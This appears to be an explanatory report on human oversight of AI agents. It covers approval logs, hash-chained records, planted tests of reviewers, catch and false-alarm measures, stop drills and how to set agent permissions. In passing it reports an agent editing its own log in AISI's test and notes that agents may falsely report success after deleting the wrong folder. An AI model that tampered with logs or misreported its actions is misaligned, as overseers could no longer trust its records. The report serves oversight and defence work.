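A written policy can settle in advance who may stop an agent. Passi and Singh advise organisations to name the people who can halt a run, withdraw credentials, have a task redone, inspect the logs or contest a result before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who sees the payroll folder disappearing can then stop the agent without first finding a manager. They also recommend securing access to the vendor's logs and the right to an independent review before adopting an agent, because a vendor may be less helpful after something goes wrong.

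Records are essential after an incident. Anthropic could notify the organisations its models had broken into because it had kept the transcripts. Incidents can also change later practice. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing when agents acted against real people in its July test, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

A good record can also protect the overseer from unfair blame. If the log contains only her name and the word "approved", she looks responsible for the lost payroll files. If it also shows that her screen cut off the folder's name and that 40 other requests were waiting, her employer shares the responsibility and knows what to fix.

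### What should a log hold?

For actions that need approval, five entries cover most of what an investigator would want to know.

| Entry | Weak version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | "Delete old files" | The exact command, the 412 files it covers and the user's original request |
| What the reviewer saw | "Reviewer notified" | A copy of the screen, including anything it cut off |
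| Time taken | "Approved 14:03" | Displayed at 14:03:10, answered at 14:03:12 |
| Decision | "Approved" | Who approved it, for which files, until when, and which rule sent it to her |
| Effect | "Command completed" | 412 files moved to the bin, and a payroll error on the first of the next month |

The proposed action and what the reviewer's screen showed need separate entries because they can differ, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. The review time is useful mainly when it is short, since nobody can read a list of 412 files in two seconds, but taking ten minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read it. The record of the action's effect should come from the storage service, because the agent may report success after deleting the wrong folder.

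The agent must not be able to edit the log, as one did in AISI's test. A common technique is to chain the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and the fingerprint of every later entry. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere else. The fingerprints also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

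Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private data and turn into surveillance of workers. They suggest giving each audience only the part of the log it needs, with a shared identifier that links every version to the same action. A developer might need the full sequence of commands, while the gym customer who lost her place on the waiting list needs to know that an agent removed her, on whose behalf, and whom to ask for a correction. Only one of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described a way for people to challenge an action.

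### Does evidence for each action only create more paper?

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion site, proposes that companies document oversight for every consequential action instead of once per model. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action can pass a safety test on its own, but together they can amount to stealing the data and removing the original. Under the proposal, the system would allow each action, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason in a log that reveals tampering.

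The system would also record how uncertain its risk estimate was. Suppose a company wants a person to review any action whose risk might exceed 0.5. An action with an estimated risk of 0.4 and a range of 0.35 to 0.45 can go ahead. An action with the same estimate but a range of 0.15 to 0.85 goes to the reviewer.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the proposal starts too late, because the company should first have to justify giving one agent permission to read, export and delete. Wehrung also worries that supervising every action could become permanent suspicion, and points out that regulators don't review every keystroke in a bank. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the proposal, replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and show people only a small fraction. Sirkkavaara adds that without evidence of what an agent did with its permissions, outsiders have only the company's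 word that granting them was sensible.

Both have a point, but Wehrung's question should come first, because if an agent has no permission to delete, nobody needs evidence about its deletions. For the permissions that remain, there is a real danger of producing more paperwork. Eight agents that together send a reviewer 192 requests an hour generate 1,536 approval records in an eight-hour day. Rereading them at 15 seconds each would take more than six hours, so people would read few of them.

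The value of a log depends largely on what produces it. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose making evidence a by-product of enforcement. In their design, which nobody has yet tested in practice, the gateway that decides on each request also records the decision. A separate program that only records what the agents do could produce an equally impressive log without ever stopping anything.

A company can test whether its logging component enforces a control or only records actions by switching it off in a copy of the storage account. If agents can still delete files, the component only records. If they can't, it enforces a control, but a fault in it will also hold up legitimate work. That risk is reasonable for emptying the bin, but probably not for removing every scratch file.

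## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

Switching off a component in a copy of the storage account shows only whether that component can block a deletion. To measure how often the whole arrangement, including its people, blocks the deletions it should in time, a company can stage harmless versions of the actions it fears and count the outcomes.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Example result |
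|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Dangerous requests blocked ÷ dangerous requests reviewed | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests reviewed | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Coverage | Consequential actions that pass an enforcement point ÷ all consequential actions | 19 of 20, or 95% |
| Stop time | Time from the first warning to the agent's last change | 3 minutes |
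| Share restored | Damaged files correctly recovered ÷ damaged files | 90 of 100, or 90% |

Coverage matters because a reviewer can't refuse a request she never sees. If 5% of dangerous actions bypass her through a script and she catches 80% of the rest, she blocks 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all dangerous actions.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies using agents to develop AI test their automated monitors and human reviewers together. Testers would plant flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both. According to the paper, nobody has yet published such a test of human reviewers. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

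### What an approval rate hides

The approval rate, which most companies already know, is weak evidence of whether their oversight works. If reviewers receive 10,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, rejecting only the dangerous ones produces an approval rate of 99.9%, while approving everything produces a rate of 100%.

| Reviewers | Approval rate | Dangerous actions approved, out of 10 |
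|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 99.9% | 0 |
| Catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, and refuse nothing harmless | 99.99% | 8.6 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 10 |
| Refuse 300 harmless prompts and no dangerous ones | 97% | 10 |

If reviewers see 10,000 prompts and refuse only 300 harmless ones, their approval rate is 97%, the same rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users, but they are no safer than reviewers who approve everything.

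### Good judgement or mere caution?

A reviewer can raise her catch rate just by refusing more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates her ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones from her readiness to refuse. It assumes that each request gives her an impression of danger, stronger on average for dangerous requests, and that she refuses when the impression passes some threshold. Her ability (*d′*) and her threshold (*c*) follow from two rates:

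*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A lower *c* means she refuses more readily.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Relaxed | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
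| Refuses 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |

By this measure the cautious and relaxed reviewers are equally able. In a day of 10,000 prompts, the cautious one would catch two more dangerous actions than the relaxed one and refuse 1,998 more harmless ones. Her threshold is better only if a missed harm is worse for the company than 999 needless refusals. The company can set the threshold by telling its reviewers how cautious to be, but a low *d′* calls for better information, training or more time.

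The usual formula can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners were told to flag bags more readily. Their *d′* fell, although an instruction shouldn't make anyone less able. One likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a version that gives the false alarm rate half the weight:

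*dₐ = 1.26 × [z(catch rate) − 0.5 × z(false alarm rate)]*

By this measure the cautious reviewer scores 1.95 and the relaxed one 1.47, so they are no longer equal. Nobody has established which version of the measure suits agents' commands. A company should report both underlying rates alongside any score.

Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate *d′* for Anthropic's testers, but if they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, it was zero.

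A new approval screen can change the threshold without improving anyone's judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't reveal such shifts. Small tests can also produce a catch rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half to the number caught and one to the number of tests. Ten catches in ten then count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

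### How to plant a test

For the storage account, a test team could take a real request from last month and change the folder to one that another program uses. The harness would then show it to the reviewer among her ordinary requests, with the usual details. As in Anthropic's experiment, nothing harmful runs even if she approves it, because the harness sends nothing to the storage service.

A test of this kind examines only the reviewer. To check coverage, the team also needs to run real deletion commands on decoy folders of worthless files. It should try every route an agent could take, including the delete tool, a script, a browser and a helper agent. If a decoy disappears without approval, the team has found a gap. The account that runs these tests should have access only to decoys, so that a mistyped folder name can't delete real files.

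About half of the planted requests should be harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a folder called "payroll_test" that no program uses. Because the team knows these requests are harmless, it can reliably measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse them. Including them also keeps reviewers from learning to refuse anything odd on the assumption that it is a test.

Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. The team should vary the time of day, the agent and the number of ordinary requests before each test. Someone on duty must be able to reveal a test immediately if a reviewer responds by shutting down real work.

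Making tests realistic takes effort, as a forensic laboratory in Houston found when it slipped invented cases into its analysts' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts spotted 51 of 901 completed tests. The giveaways included handwriting too neat for a police officer and kits with consecutive case numbers. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

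The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each test they spotted and charged them a dollar for each wrong guess. It then used the reasons they gave for their guesses to improve later tests. A company could add an "I think this is a test" button to its approval screen and exclude the tests that reviewers spot from the catch rate. If a reviewer blocks 24 of 30 planted deletions but recognises six of those 24 as tests, her catch rate on the remaining deletions is 18 of 24, or 75%.

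### What airports and clinics found

Many airports use software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of them. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners would therefore probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. An organisation that tests its reviewers with a planted command as obvious as "delete all production data" would likewise overestimate how many real harmful commands they would catch.

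Screeners have done much worse in undercover tests of whole checkpoints. ABC News reported that US screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests. In one, a tester set off an alarm, and the staff who searched him by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Testers later got through about 80% of the time, according to Fortune (2017). These results show that people can score well at recognising pictures on a screen while the checkpoint around them fails. The results come from different airports and years, so the gap doesn't measure any one weakness.

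It also matters who runs the tests. The US Government Accountability Office reports that when a contractor repeated undercover tests that local airport staff had been running, screeners did worse. The security agency concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because airports had struggled to keep the tests secret. The agency's newer guidance bars airports from recruiting testers who work there and calls for varying the day and hour of the tests.

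Even experts can do better in an announced test than in routine work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 breast X-rays with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in a session they knew was a study, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The sessions differed in more than the share of cancers, but a company that tests its reviewers in a training room should likewise expect them to do better there than in their routine work.

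Frequent tests also change the performance they measure. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants another ten, its reviewers see dangerous requests eleven times as often. That may keep them alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the tests continue.

### How many tests are enough?

If a reviewer catches all 30 planted requests, her true miss rate could still be almost 10%. With a true miss rate *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

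*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For large *n*, this is roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed to rule out a miss rate above 1% from about 300 to about 475. The tests also have to differ from one another, because 300 copies of the same command show only that the reviewer recognises that command.

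Tests also take up reviewing time. The Houston laboratory aimed for one test per 20 real cases. For the reviewer with eight agents, that rate would raise the average combined time for waiting and review from 75 seconds to 94. One test per 100 requests would raise it only to 78 seconds and still produce 300 tests in about 20 working days.

### Stop and restore drills

Organisations need to practise responding to dangerous requests as well as catching them. Pistillo and colleagues divide incident response into the time it takes a monitor to raise a flag, a person to look at it, and somebody to fix the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came between the start of the review and the stop, so a monitor twice as fast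 would have saved less than eight minutes.

A company can measure its stop time with a script that deletes numbered dummy files at 20 a minute. If the warning appears after file 20 and the last deletion is file 80, the stop took three minutes, regardless of when the reviewer pressed the button. The company should repeat the drill at lunchtime, at night and when the usual reviewer is away. It should report the slowest result as well as the average, since an average of four minutes may include one drill that took 30 because only one person knew the password.

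The drill should also include a flood of alarms. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at Anthropic, who review 50 flags a week, would take years to clear 5,000, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends injecting other faults, such as delayed responses, corrupted results and helper agents that don't answer, and checking whether the system contains the fault or spreads it.

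In a restore drill, the team deletes 1,000 dummy files while a colleague edits other files nearby, then recovers the deleted files. If 950 come back correctly but 20 of the colleague's edits disappear, the company should report both numbers. It should also run a copy of the payroll program on the restored folder, because a restored file can still be unreadable to the program that needs it.

### When to test again

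A test result applies only to the arrangement that the company tested, so the company should test again when that arrangement changes. A new model may make different mistakes, so the team should repeat old tests and write new ones from its actual requests. If the company adds a tool or connection, it should run new coverage tests. If it redesigns the approval screen, it should measure catch and false alarm rates again. If the reviewer goes from four agents to eight, the company should test her at the heavier load. It should also keep testing on a schedule even if nothing changes, since Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers' skills to decline as they delegate more.

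A small retest can detect only a large change in the catch rate. Thirty tests after an update would probably reveal a collapse, but reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tests before the update and 290 after.

An update can also stop the tests. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-image results in one year. The security agency said it had switched off the image-planting software on new X-ray machines because it was incompatible with them.

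### Deciding what the agent may do

Test results become useful when they change an agent's permissions. A rough estimate for one kind of action is

*permanent losses = dangerous actions attempted × (1 − coverage × catch rate) × (1 − share restored)*

Suppose agents attempt 50 harmful moves to the bin and 50 harmful permanent deletions a year. With 95% coverage and an 80% catch rate, 12 of each get through. If staff can restore 90% of files from the bin, the moves cause 1.2 permanent losses a year and the deletions cause 12.

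The company should withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything permanently. For moves to the bin, improving recovery would help more than improving review. If drills showed that staff could restore items 99% of the time, the company would have an average of only one loss every two years, even without a reviewer. The reviewer could then spend her time on actions nobody can undo.

If 30 tests give a catch rate of 80%, the true rate could still be 61%, and then 21 of the deletions would get through instead of 12. A company should therefore use the low end of the range when deciding whether to widen agents' permissions. Planted tests also can't show how often agents attempt something dangerous, so the company has to estimate that from logs and past incidents.

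Setting the rules before seeing the results helps, because a manager who wants faster agents can find reasons to excuse a miss. The company might withdraw a permission as soon as one decoy disappears without approval, and widen it only after 300 varied tests without a miss. Somebody must also be responsible for fixing the weaknesses the tests find. Undercover testers at US airports submitted nine weaknesses for repair from 2015 onwards, and the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, according to Defense Daily.

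### Can planted tests backfire?

Mitchell and colleagues worry that managers could use planted tests against reviewers, and that worry is reasonable when each reviewer has taken only a few tests. If ten equally good reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% each take 30 tests, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 22 percentage points, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would be punishing bad luck. Until each reviewer has taken far more tests, the results should be used to judge the oversight arrangement as a whole. Airports do send individual screeners for retraining when they miss too many planted images, but screeners see such images frequently.

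If the company turns the scores into targets, it should count false alarms as well as catches. A manager judged on the team's results may choose easy tests or hint at when they are coming, so it is better for people who report to someone else to run the tests. The Houston laboratory arranged its tests this way, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. A small company could hardly afford that, but it could ask another team to write and run a few tests a week.

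The hardest objection to answer is that people can plant only the harms they have thought of. A reviewer who catches 300 planted deletions may still approve every refusal that kept students from meeting their professor. Tests that span several requests would cover some such harms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests giving reviewers a finished run and asking them to work out what happened and where somebody could have intervened. This can expose a gap that nobody planted, such as a step that no reviewer ever sees. A high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch harms nobody has imagined, so the company's protection against those harms depends on how much it let the agent reach.
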